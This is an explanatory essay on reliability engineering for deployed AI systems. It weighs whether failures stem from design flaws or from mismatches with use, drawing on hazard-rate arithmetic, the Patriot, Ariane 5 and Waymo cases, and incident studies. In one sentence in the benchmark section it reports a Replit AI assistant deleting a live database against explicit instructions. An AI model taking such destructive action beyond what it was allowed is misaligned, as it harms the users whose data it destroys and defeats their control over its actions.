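# Whether deployed AI systems inevitably fail, and what reliability engineering says about breakdown

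## The claim that working machines must break, and the terms needed to judge it

Reliability engineering estimates how likely a machine is to keep working, for how long, and under what conditions. Its mathematics began with nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers, who used it to set their prices, according to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Engineers have since applied it to fuel pumps and memory chips, and some now apply it to AI. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) covers deployed AI systems, each made up of a model, the data, software, tools and permissions it works with, and the people who use and oversee it. In one example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and does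 the wrong thing, yet no single part seems to have failed.

Many writers hold that machines put to work must break, but they do not all mean the same thing. The plainest version is that every system fails eventually. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, put it this way in Mind Matters' *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually* (2020): "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that complex systems produce accidents by their nature, because their parts interact in unforeseen ways. Others hold that machines break because people use them for work the designers never had in mind. *The Cult of AI*, from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, similarly says that AI goes wrong when people put it in roles that do not suit it, expect more of it than it can do, or assume the world is simpler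 than it is.

Some of these claims could be true and others false. A light bulb that burns out after ten years in an ordinary lamp supports the saying that everything fails eventually, but it is hardly a complex system and nobody misused it.

### Failures, faults and the operating envelope

A failure is an event in which a system does not do what somebody requires of it, within stated limits. This definition is close to the wording of an international standard in *Failure (glossary)*, an entry in SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineers. Whether an event counts as a failure therefore depends on the requirement and the limits. Yampolskiy predicted that joke-writing software will occasionally fail to be funny. Such software will probably fail soon if its owner requires every joke to be funny, but it may run for years without a failure if one good joke in five is enough. Nancy Leveson,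 an engineer at MIT, made the general point in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that there can be no failure without a stated or assumed requirement, because any behaviour is then acceptable.

A fault is a defect in a system that can lead to a failure under certain conditions. According to *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a fault lies dormant until something activates it. It then puts part of the system into a wrong state, called an error. If the error spreads to the point where users interact with the system, the service fails. Many errors never get that far. A programmer might, for example, type a wrong sign in a little-used branch of a ship's navigation program. The fault exists from then on, the error arises when the branch runs and stores a false position, and the failure occurs only if the program passes that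 position on to the crew.

Standards use "error" and "fault" inconsistently, as Khlaaf warned in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). For example, in the 2015 entry for *fault* in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, a fault can result from a failure rather than cause it.

Electropedia's *failure* (2020) defines failure as the loss of an item's ability to perform a required function, and a note adds that the definition does not apply to items consisting only of software. The entry gives no reason, but a likely one is that software does not lose an ability it once had. A bearing wears out, whereas a program with a wrong line in it could never handle certain inputs, though the fault can go unnoticed until one of them arrives. For AI, it is therefore safer to count the occasions when the system does not perform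 as required than to look for a moment when it lost the ability to do so.

A system's operating envelope is the set of users, inputs, surroundings and tasks for which its makers say it should work. Leveson gives the example of a driver who brakes too late to avoid the car in front. The brakes did not fail, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. Engineers of self-driving cars call the envelope an "operational design domain". Khlaaf took the idea from that field and argued that general-purpose AI models mostly lack such an envelope. People can use these models for almost anything, so an assessor has no limited set of conditions to check them against.

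A manufacturer can define a product's operating envelope, the conditions in which it is meant to work, so narrowly that nearly every breakdown counts as misuse. The product then looks reliable on paper, even if a driver braking outside those conditions hits the car in front. Engineers treat whether the brakes failed as a question of reliability and whether anyone was hurt as a question of safety.

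### Reliability and safety

Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. The definition includes the conditions because reliability depends on them. In an example from an Auburn University engineering text, a new passenger tyre has a reliability of almost 100% over 500 miles of interstate highway, but almost zero under racing conditions at the Indianapolis 500.

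Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. *Engineering a Safer World* gives a chemical plant as an example of a system that is reliable but unsafe. The plant produces its chemicals day after day while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood. A railway signal that turns red whenever its own circuit breaks can be safe but unreliable. If the circuit breaks every week, the trains run late, but the failure does not make them collide.

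Improving either reliability or safety can reduce the other. In Leveson's example, a stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure inside is higher and the damage may be worse.

Khlaaf accuses AI developers of confusing the two ideas by assuming that a model is safe if it behaves as they intended. Safety engineers, on this account, ask what harm could follow even if a system met its specification perfectly, as the chemical plant does.

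Several engineering disciplines deal with failure. Engineers use reliability theory to estimate the probability of failure over time from records of past failures. Failure-mode analysis lists the ways a system can fail, with the causes of each, the signs that would reveal it and the controls that might prevent or limit it. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) describes the aim of safety engineering as preventing foreseeable accidents and reducing the effects of unforeseeable ones.

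### The arithmetic of failure

Let T be the time at which a system first fails. The reliability function R(t) is the probability that T is later than t, meaning that the system is still working at time t. For a system that works when new, R(0) = 1, and R(t) never increases after that.

The hazard rate h(t) is the rate of failure at time t among systems that have not yet failed. NIST compares it to a speedometer, since it gives a rate at one instant and may change at the next. To estimate it, an engineer counts survivors. If 1,000 pumps are still running at the start of a 720-hour month and two of them fail during it, the hazard rate for that month is about 2 / (1,000 × 720), or 2.8 failures per million hours. Pumps that broke in earlier months play no part. In the notation of IEEE's *Hazard Function*, where f(t) is the probability density of the failure time and F(t) = 1 − R(t) is the probability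 of failure by time t,

h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t)).

The cumulative hazard H(t) is the running total of h from time zero to time t. If the hazard rate is the speedometer, the cumulative hazard is the odometer. It determines reliability completely:

R(t) = exp(−H(t)).

The formula follows from the definition of the hazard rate. In a very short interval dt, a fraction h(t)dt of the surviving systems fail, so R shrinks by that fraction. The logarithm of R therefore falls at the rate h(t). It starts at zero, so at time t it equals −H(t).

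Suppose a system has a constant hazard rate of one failure per million hours and runs for 10,000 hours, or nearly fourteen months of continuous operation. Then H = 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.01, and R = exp(−0.01), or about 0.990, so the chance of a failure in that time is about 1%. When H is this small, the chance of failure nearly equals H, so engineers often just multiply the rate by the hours. Over long periods, this shortcut overstates the risk. At a million hours it gives a 100% chance of failure, while the formula gives about 63%.

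Strictly, the hazard rate applies to things that fail once and are then discarded. For repairable systems, NIST prefers to count repeated failures and speak of a rate of occurrence. Most AI systems are repairable in this sense. Pan and colleagues count retraining a model or narrowing its permissions as repairs, and compare the rate of failures before and after. The unit of exposure, meaning the amount of use over which one counts failures, may also differ. Hours suit a pump, but for AI the unit may be miles driven, hours spent on tasks or calls to a software tool.

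Khlaaf doubts that such rates suit software. Hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas a software failure has a definite cause that remains until somebody changes the design. This is a good objection to treating a failure rate as a fixed property of a program, but a weaker objection to using probability. Khlaaf's example is a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly touch the same variable at the same moment. The fault is permanent, but the collisions can still have a rate, which depends on how people use the program and will change with new users or a heavier load. A failure rate for software therefore means little without a description of how the software is used.

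### What a reliability claim needs

Pan and colleagues require any claim that an AI system is reliable to come with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence.

Their definition of failure includes wrong answers, unauthorised actions, breaches of privacy or policy, and unsafe use of tools. Where a system reasons its way to an answer, it also includes correct answers that rest on invalid reasoning. A system that detects a gap in its own reasoning and passes the case to a human has worked correctly. This is a strict standard, and a buyer who needs only the right answer could reasonably choose a looser one. NIST leaves that choice to the engineer and the customer, but they do have to make it, because two people with different definitions will compute different reliabilities from the same log.

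The envelope specifies the intended users, the expected inputs, the tools the system relies on, and the drift and hostile behaviour the system should withstand. The evidence comes from tests before release and from monitoring and incident analysis afterwards. Pan and colleagues want the affected parts tested again after any change to the prompt, model, tools or workflow, because the old results came from a different system.

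One such claim concerns self-driving cars on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. It uses the reports that the state requires from testing companies and counts a failure each time a car leaves autonomous mode, which is called a disengagement. Waymo had the most disengagements of the four companies, 224, while Zoox had 58. But Zoox's cars disengaged about seven times as often per mile, at 0.593 times per thousand miles compared with 0.083 for Waymo's. These figures don't measure crashes, and they miss cases where a car does something dangerous and nobody takes over.

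Average accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, meets none of these requirements. The pass mark is not an adequate definition of failure, because it usually applies only to the final result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mean success rate counts a harmless formatting error the same as the deletion of files. The paper cites a real case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database against explicit instructions. The task list does not define an envelope either, because it is a sample that the benchmark's makers chose, and it doesn't specify who will use the system, how they will phrase their requests or which tools will be out of order on a given day. The score also comes without a period of use or a count of exposure, so nobody can calculate R(t) from a figure such as "90%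 correct".

The average also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Suppose two AI agents each score 90% on a hundred tasks, but one always fails the same ten, while the other has a one-in-ten chance of failing any task on any try. If a tester runs every task ten times, the steady agent gets ninety tasks right on all ten tries, and the erratic one about thirty-five, since 0.9 to the tenth power is roughly 0.35. The steady agent's owner can give the ten bad tasks to a person, but the erratic agent's owner doesn't know which tasks to hand over.

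Rabanser and colleagues measured this difference by taking the success rate p on each task and averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, which gives the steady agent a score of 1 and the erratic one 0.64. They combined this with other measures of consistency, robustness and predictability and tested 15 models on two benchmarks. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose markedly but overall reliability rose only a little. Their overall reliability score weights its three components equally, and a different weighting could widen or narrow the gap between the two trends. They left safety out of the score because, they argued, an average would hide rare disasters. The study also came out before the models of autumn 2026, so it does not measure the gap for those models.

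## Design flaw or mismatch with use

Many people who expect deployed AI systems to fail blame how the systems are used rather than how they are designed. *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, takes roughly this view. Its examples include face recognition systems that make serious errors with people of colour, road-sign readers that take a bird-stained stop sign for a speed limit, and missile defences that mistake airliners for warplanes. In many such failures, according to the column, the machine was working in a context its makers had not designed or trained it for.

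Written out in steps, the mismatch argument goes like this:

1. Every design rests on a finite number of assumptions about how and where people will use the system.
2. Sooner or later, real use departs from some of those assumptions.
3. A system outside its assumptions can fail even though nothing in it is broken.
4. So working systems fail because of how people apply them, not because of how engineers designed them.

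Designers make a finite number of assumptions, but a single assumption can cover an unlimited number of cases. A program that sorts any list of whole numbers will sort lists that nobody has written yet. Reliability depends on how broad the assumptions are and how much margin the engineers left. Even the designers of a trained AI system may not know either of these, because many of the assumptions are in the training data and nobody wrote them down. Khlaaf writes that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns.

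Whether people come to use a system in ways its designers didn't assume depends on how freely they can use it and for how long. For example, a lift that can't move when overloaded keeps its passengers within the load its designers assumed. Many machines are also scrapped before anyone uses them in an unusual way. The second step therefore describes a strong tendency, mostly among flexible systems that many people use over a long time.

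The third step is true, but it means only that a system *can* fail outside its assumptions. Some systems keep working there, and some detect the problem. The column denies that neural networks can do this, arguing that they cannot read their context or warn a user who applies them wrongly. That is too strong for current language models, which receive a description of the situation with each request and sometimes ask a question or decline.

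Even if all three steps hold, the conclusion does not follow. They show that some failures can come from application, but any number of others could still come from design. The stained stop sign is an example. Birds soil signs on ordinary roads, where the makers of a sign reader expect it to work. If the training pictures contained only clean signs, the training data did not match the intended use, which is a design flaw. The argument needs a mismatch between the intended use and the actual use.

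### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a US Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

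When a Patriot's radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be next, and the radar then examines only that part of the sky, known as the range gate. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time. The computer counted time in whole tenths of a second and had to convert the count to seconds and fractions of a second. But one tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. The converted time therefore fell behind by one second every twelve days.

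That is a good clock by household standards, but a Scud flies at about five times the speed of sound. GAO calculated how far the range gate would move from the target as the battery kept running:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
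| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the Scud would be outside the gate, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The case for mismatch is that the Army used the Patriot in a way its designers had not expected. They built it for Europe, to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, and expected crews to move it after a few hours so that the enemy could not find it. Over four hours the clock error grows to about 0.014 seconds, and an aircraft at Mach 2 travels about nine metres in that time. In Saudi Arabia the Army put batteries in permanent positions and left them on. No part of the Dhahran battery had broken, and switching it off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the error to zero.

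On the other hand, the arithmetic was wrong from the first tenth of a second, in both Europe and Arabia, and the Army's engineers eventually dealt with it by changing the software. The Scud was not an entirely unfamiliar target either, since the Patriot had by then evolved to defend against short-range ballistic missiles as well as aircraft.

The imprecise conversion was a fault, but for the Patriot as originally designed, the failure is better read as a mismatch with use than as a design flaw. A battery that ran for a few hours against aircraft would not have failed because of the imprecision.

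That description fits the Army's handling of the weapon in February 1991 less well. On 11 February the office in charge of the Patriot received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The office knew that the system loses a Scud at 50%, which by simple proportion would take 20 hours, but nobody did the calculation. Officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. In the meantime, an instruction to restart every few hours would have kept the battery within its limits. If a system includes its operating instructions and the people who issue them, the Patriot system had a flaw by then.

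### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its maiden flight on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the breakup to software that the rocket did not need.

The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures how a rocket is moving and which way it points. Ariane 5's engineers had taken the software almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine aligned the system before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the launch team could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds. This proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown, but its engineers kept the feature, presumably because they saw no reason to alter software that worked.

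As the rocket climbed, the routine tried to convert a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value was too large because Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. The computer reported an error and shut itself down, as its specification required, an instant after its identical backup had done the same. The main computer then processed the diagnostic data it received as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart.

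The Ariane 5 failure looks like a clear case of mismatch with use. The software was written for Ariane 4, where it had never failed in this way because the rocket's trajectory kept the value safely below the limit. Nothing in the software had worn out, but Ariane 5 was faster.

The Board, however, blamed "specification and design errors", and *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's announcement of the findings, repeated that conclusion. The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error. They protected only four, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload under 80% and believed the other three were physically limited or had a wide margin of safety. The Board found no evidence that anybody had checked this belief against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for the inertial reference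 system. A ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the problem.

The Board was right, and the stronger evidence for its verdict is that Ariane 5 was flying the trajectory it was designed for. The unprotected variable is weaker evidence, since leaving it unprotected did no harm on Ariane 4. The inertial reference system met unfamiliar conditions because the rocket's designers had put it there, so the component's mismatch with its use was a design flaw in the rocket. At Dhahran, by contrast, the users had moved the whole system into new conditions.

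The designers also decided what would happen once an assumption failed. According to the Board, the decision to stop the processor finally proved fatal. Both units were working and could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's attitude. The engineers had specified a shutdown because they had in mind random hardware faults, for which switching to a backup makes sense. Designers therefore determine much of what a system does when conditions fall outside its design assumptions, although the mismatch argument treats that behavior as beyond their control.

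Among other remedies, the Board asked that every mission-critical device come with a statement of its limits, and that reviewers identify the code's implicit assumptions about its input values. ESA committed to switching off the alignment routine after lift-off, preventing faults from shutting down the processor, and testing the electronics with real trajectories.

### Whether software can break at all

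The Ariane board remarked in passing that software does not fail in the same sense as a mechanical system. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) defends the stronger claim that a copy of a program cannot malfunction at all.

The argument depends on the difference between a type, such as a model of starter motor, and a token, such as the motor in one particular car. A token "dysfunctions" if it does its job less reliably or less well than one can justifiably expect of its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth dysfunctions because it sometimes fails to start the car when a normal motor of that model would. Copies of a program all contain the same instructions, so a flaw in the program doesn't make one copy worse than the others. If a programmer means to multiply two numbers but writes a plus sign, every copy correctly adds them as instructed, and the mistake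 is the programmer's. If one copy does behave worse than the rest, the cause is the hardware.

Floridi and his co-authors also recognise "misfunction", in which an artefact does its job but has an avoidable harmful side effect, like a camera that takes good pictures but burns the photographer's hand. They allow that a program as a type can misfunction in a loose sense. For example, a word processor that restarts whenever somebody mixes left-to-right and right-to-left text misfunctions compared with a rival that doesn't. But they trace this, too, to an error in the design or the specification.

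This supports the mismatch argument's claim that software can let people down even when nothing in it is broken. But if no copy can break, the blame for an ordinary bug falls on the design, and the mismatch argument concludes the opposite. Floridi and colleagues leave some room for mismatch in a footnote about a missile designed for slow aircraft. They write that its inability to hit a modern jet fighter is irrelevant to whether it is functioning properly.

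The Patriot is still an awkward case for Floridi and colleagues. If two batteries have the same software and sound hardware, but one was restarted an hour ago and the other has been on for four days, the first can track a Scud while the second looks for it hundreds of metres from its actual position. Floridi and colleagues could answer that both copies would drift by the same amount after the same running time, so the program deserves the criticism. This is correct, but a crew under attack needs to know whether its own copy will work now.

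In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, de Haas and Houkes (2025) reply directly to the argument by disputing two of its assumptions. The first is that software engineers have complete control over what a machine does. De Haas and Houkes answer that software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably. That is a good reason not to blame the engineers, but a fault nobody could have found is still in the design. De Haas and Houkes object more effectively to the second assumption, that software is self-contained. Running a modern program involves many activities by many people, so its performance can get worse without a hardware failure or a design error.

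Deployed AI systems fit this description well. If two factories installed the same maintenance assistant with the same model, and one let its library of procedures go out of date, the assistant there would give worse advice even though its hardware was sound and its program was identical to the other factory's. Whether to call that a software malfunction is partly a matter of taste. De Haas and Houkes observe that in cases like this, there is often no single clear answer to what failed and who could have anticipated it.

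### Foreseeable use

A design that ignores a use its makers could easily have foreseen is a bad design. This is the main objection to the mismatch argument, and it could reduce the distinction between design flaw and mismatch to a matter of labels. After any failure, the manufacturer can blame mismatch by claiming, for example, that the product was never meant for wet roads, while the customer can blame the design because it should have allowed for rain.

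The way to tell a design flaw from a mismatch with use is to ask what the designers knew or could have found out at the time about the conditions of use, and how much work it would have taken to allow for them. Ariane 5's designers knew its planned trajectory and could have tested for it on the ground. The Patriot's original designers would have had to foresee a different war, although by 21 February 1991 the Army had the necessary figures and needed only to send a clearer message. Under this test, the answer doesn't depend on who writes the assumptions after the failure, though some cases will stay in dispute because foreseeability comes in degrees.

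The European Union's AI Act similarly distinguishes a system's "intended purpose" from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The intended purpose is the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, technical documentation, and sales and promotional material. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of both. A company therefore cannot advertise a product for one use and exclude that use in the small print, and it cannot ignore a foreseeable misuse merely because the manual forbids it. Regulators and courts will have to decide how much foresight is reasonable.

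Car makers use two international standards that divide hazards by whether a system has malfunctioned. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a car's electrical or electronic systems malfunction, whether because of broken parts or software bugs, which the standard classes as systematic failures. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the system is not good enough for the situation or a driver misuses it in a foreseeable way. For example, ISO 26262 applies if a car fails to detect a pedestrian because a camera wire broke, while ISO 21448 applies if low sun dazzled an intact camera.

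Low sun is an everyday condition, so a camera that cannot cope with it has a design flaw if its maker sold it for everyday driving, even though nothing in the camera is broken. The mismatch argument's move from its third step to its conclusion confuses having no broken parts with having no design flaw. ISO 21448 distinguishes the two problems. Under the standard, engineers should look for the conditions that trigger failures when nothing is broken, and then improve the system or restrict its use.

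### Waymo's freeway service

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, restricted the use of its cars in this way in May 2026. It stopped carrying passengers on freeways in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami while it worked on how the cars handled construction zones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). Service on ordinary streets continued.

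Waymo described the incidents behind the pause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, on 17 June. In six events on 11 and 19 April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. They had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

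This was a design flaw, because Waymo chose to offer rides on freeways, and freeways have roadworks. The company told Fox Business (*Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*) that its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, so it must have known they were common. The recall filing calls the behaviour a defect and estimates that all 3,871 driving systems it covers have it. Floridi and colleagues would expect this, since every copy of the software shares the same design.

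Limiting the conditions in which a system is used makes it safer only to the extent that someone can enforce the limits. Taking Waymo's cars off freeways protected road workers, though it didn't repair the software, because Waymo owns the cars and could keep them away. A manufacturer that sells cars to the public and adds "not for use near roadworks" to the manual can't control where owners drive them.

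Some limits are also easier to enforce than others. Waymo had a separate problem with flooded roads, and on 20 April it narrowed its cars' approved scope of operation to exclude more conditions with a raised risk of floodwater on faster roads, Fox Business reported. A month later, floodwater in Atlanta stranded one of its cars, and Waymo paused its service there. A car can stay off freeways because they are on the map, but a flood has to be forecast or recognised before the car reaches it.

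Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June, according to the updated filing that NHTSA received on 2 July. The software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car down when it might be inside one. But on 5 November three driverless Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets the same day, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo said the construction zone encounters caused no injuries or collisions. The November incidents may have had a different cause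 from those in May, but Waymo had again widened the operating envelope before its cars could reliably handle the conditions inside it.

### Models with no stated application

Waymo could remove freeways from its cars' scope because the cars had a defined scope. A general-purpose language model may not have one, and two possible ways of dealing with that are little help to someone deciding whether to rely on the model. One is to treat every use as intended, which rules out mismatch and makes every failure a design flaw. The other is to treat no use as intended, which means the model cannot fail because it has no requirements to meet.

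Khlaaf proposes to assess each application separately, much as aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than a "generic" vehicle for all purposes. Assessors would describe each application by its field, the people involved, the route by which harm could arise (such as the training data or the user interface), the legally protected groups it could affect, and the assets at stake. In one of Khlaaf's worked examples, a system that classifies skin cancer has learned from pictures that do not properly represent some groups of patients, so it may miss a cancer on darker skin. This problem is hard to see in an assessment of "image recognition" in general, but easy to see in an assessment of the medical application, where the assessor has to consider which patients the system will be used on.

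On this approach, the envelope is defined for the deployed system rather than for the model inside it. A hospital that uses a general-purpose model to summarise discharge letters has a purpose, a group of users and a fairly predictable kind of document. If the summaries leave out drug doses, we can sensibly ask whether the hospital's system was badly designed or a ward was using it for something else. The hospital cannot excuse itself by saying that the model's developer never planned for discharge letters, any more than Ariane 5's engineers could blame Ariane 4's, because whoever builds a component into a new system is also a designer. Under a similar principle in the AI Act, an organisation that changes the intended purpose of an AI system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of its provider.

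The developer still bears some responsibility for a mismatch. Its model will handle some kinds of request much better than others, whether or not anyone has written down which. A company that promotes its assistant as a help with anything has also claimed a very wide range of suitable uses, so it is in a weak position to complain that customers used the assistant for the wrong things.

Khlaaf's method requires someone to define the application and assess it. A hospital can do that before it installs a system, but a person at home who asks a general chatbot about a drug dose creates a medical application, probably without assessing it first.

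## What incident records say about causes

The Patriot and Ariane 5 failures show that a working system can fail because of either a design flaw or a mismatch between the system and its use. They can't show which cause is more common, because people remember them for being unusual. Finding that out requires collecting many failures and classifying each by cause.

Researchers and regulators have classified the causes of failures in factory controls, spacecraft, medical devices and, recently, an AI agent. Their categories don't correspond exactly to design flaw and mismatch, so a reader has to interpret how they relate. Under most interpretations, the studies attribute failures more often to wrong or incomplete requirements and to engineers' later changes than to mismatch.

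### Wrong requirements

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), analysed 34 incidents involving industrial control systems and gave each a primary cause. It published the analysis in 1995 and kept it unchanged in *Out of control* (2003). The percentages below come from FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, and the numbers of incidents are calculated from them.

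| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Engineers may follow an inadequate specification exactly and still build a dangerous machine. For example, the specification for a factory press might not mention that workers reach inside to clear jams. The omission is a design flaw if presses of that kind always jam, but if the press jams only because the factory has switched to a stickier material, the cause is a mismatch between the design and how the press is used.

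HSE's categories don't separate design flaws from mismatches, so the result depends heavily on how one classifies the specification errors. Incidents attributed to later changes, operation and maintenance make up 35% of the total, which is the most that can be mismatches if every specification error is a design flaw. The figure could be as high as 79% if every specification error is a mismatch. The lower figure is probably nearer the truth, because engineers usually specify a control system for a particular plant and can inspect its hazards. Even 35% is on the high side, since a badly maintained machine may be doing exactly the job its designers intended.

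The sample is small, so each incident moves the shares by about three percentage points. HSE also wanted the booklet to show that people could have prevented obvious defects, so it had less reason to include failures nobody could have foreseen. Those failures would support the mismatch argument most.

Robyn Lutz found similar trouble with requirements in the software of Voyager and Galileo, two NASA missions to the outer planets. In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993), Lutz examined 87 errors from Voyager and 122 from Galileo that could have had significant or catastrophic effects. For each, Lutz looked for the fault in the program, the human mistake behind it, and the weakness in the development process that made the mistake likely. In about half the cases (52% for Voyager and 47% for Galileo), the software had the required function but performed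 it wrongly. The main human mistake behind these faults was misunderstanding the requirements. Nearly half the safety-related errors in recognising requirements involved a requirement that was missing.

Engineers found all of these errors during integration and system testing, before the software went into service. Unexpected use therefore can't have caused any of them, and the sample leaves out every error that only real use would reveal.

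### Conditions nobody specified

Lutz and Mikulski later examined 189 highly critical reports from seven spacecraft in flight, in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*. Operators file these reports whenever a spacecraft does something they did not expect, even if it has no defect. Forty-four of the reports led to a change in the flight software. Engineers fixed only the code in 15 cases, fixed the design logic in nine, and added a new requirement in 11. The other nine included faulty patches and unclassified cases.

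The 11 new requirements surprised the researchers, who found that the old ones had rarely been wrong. Seven dealt with rare events, such as debris that stopped a spacecraft from determining its position. The other four made the software compensate for hardware problems, such as a damaged solar panel that failed to deploy as planned.

This is good evidence that working systems meet conditions their designers did not provide for. But new requirements account for only a quarter of the software changes, and the spacecraft were still flying the missions they were built for when they met hazards of space flight such as debris and broken panels. The designers are also hard to blame, since Lutz and Mikulski could not readily see how better work on requirements before launch would have prevented the changes.

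Their figures are also based on repairs, which can differ from causes. A broken solar panel can lead to a new software requirement even though nothing was wrong with the software. The mix of causes also depends on when researchers look. Mistakes in requirements and interfaces (the points where components exchange information) caused most of the critical problems that Lutz found before launch, but requirements caused a much smaller share in flight. Lutz and Mikulski suggest that testing had already removed many of the mistakes in the requirements.

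A larger aerospace study, Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, covers 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023 in which software behaved unexpectedly. NASA teams classified the incidents and judged that extra code could have averted 40% of them. They attributed only 16% to traditional programming errors, such as mistyped keywords or badly timed operations. They judged that nobody could reasonably have discovered the problem in advance in another 16%, which Prokop calls "unknown-unknowns".

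Some of the unknown-unknowns are failures in the intended use rather than mismatches. In 1998, for example, a Delta III rocket was lost to an oscillation in its control system that its engineers had not anticipated. The rocket was doing the job it was built for, so its design was flawed, even if the engineers could hardly have known.

The dataset's classifications can also leave out part of a failure's cause. The NASA teams classified both the Patriot and Ariane 5 failures as programming errors, and answered "no" when asked whether code was missing or the problem was an unknown-unknown. This classification omits the Army's decision to run the Patriot battery for days. Prokop sets aside the question of why people wrote the software as they did, and calls several of the judgements subjective. The study is therefore better evidence of how software misbehaves than of who or what was responsible.

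### Later changes and human operators

A fifth of HSE's incidents came from changes made after the control system entered service, and such changes appear to cause an even larger share of failures in medical software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) studied 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998, according to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007). The FDA attributed 242 of them to faulty software, and in 192 of those (almost 80%), engineers had introduced the defect while maintaining the software.

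The mismatch argument is about a fixed design in a changing world, so it doesn't easily explain these recalls, in which the design changed and the new version had a flaw. Changes in use may have prompted some of the updates, but the totals don't show how many. The recalls also involved conventional software from the 1990s, so they are only a rough guide to AI devices, whose makers may also retrain or replace a model.

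Studies of deaths seem to support the mismatch argument more strongly. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie concluded in *Computer-related accidental death* (1994) that design faults alone rarely caused fatal accidents involving computers. He found that such accidents tend to have several causes, and recommended paying more attention to how people and organisations use computers. Drawing on this work, the computer scientist Tony Hoare wrote in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996) that software errors could explain only ten or so of the several thousand deaths that investigators had reliably attributed to dependence on computers.

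However, a design fault that rarely kills on its own could still be present in most fatal accidents. Hoare's figure is also too low to include the 28 soldiers who died at Dhahran, and counting them as software deaths makes the total several times larger. MacKenzie considered the available data inadequate and called for more systematic collection.

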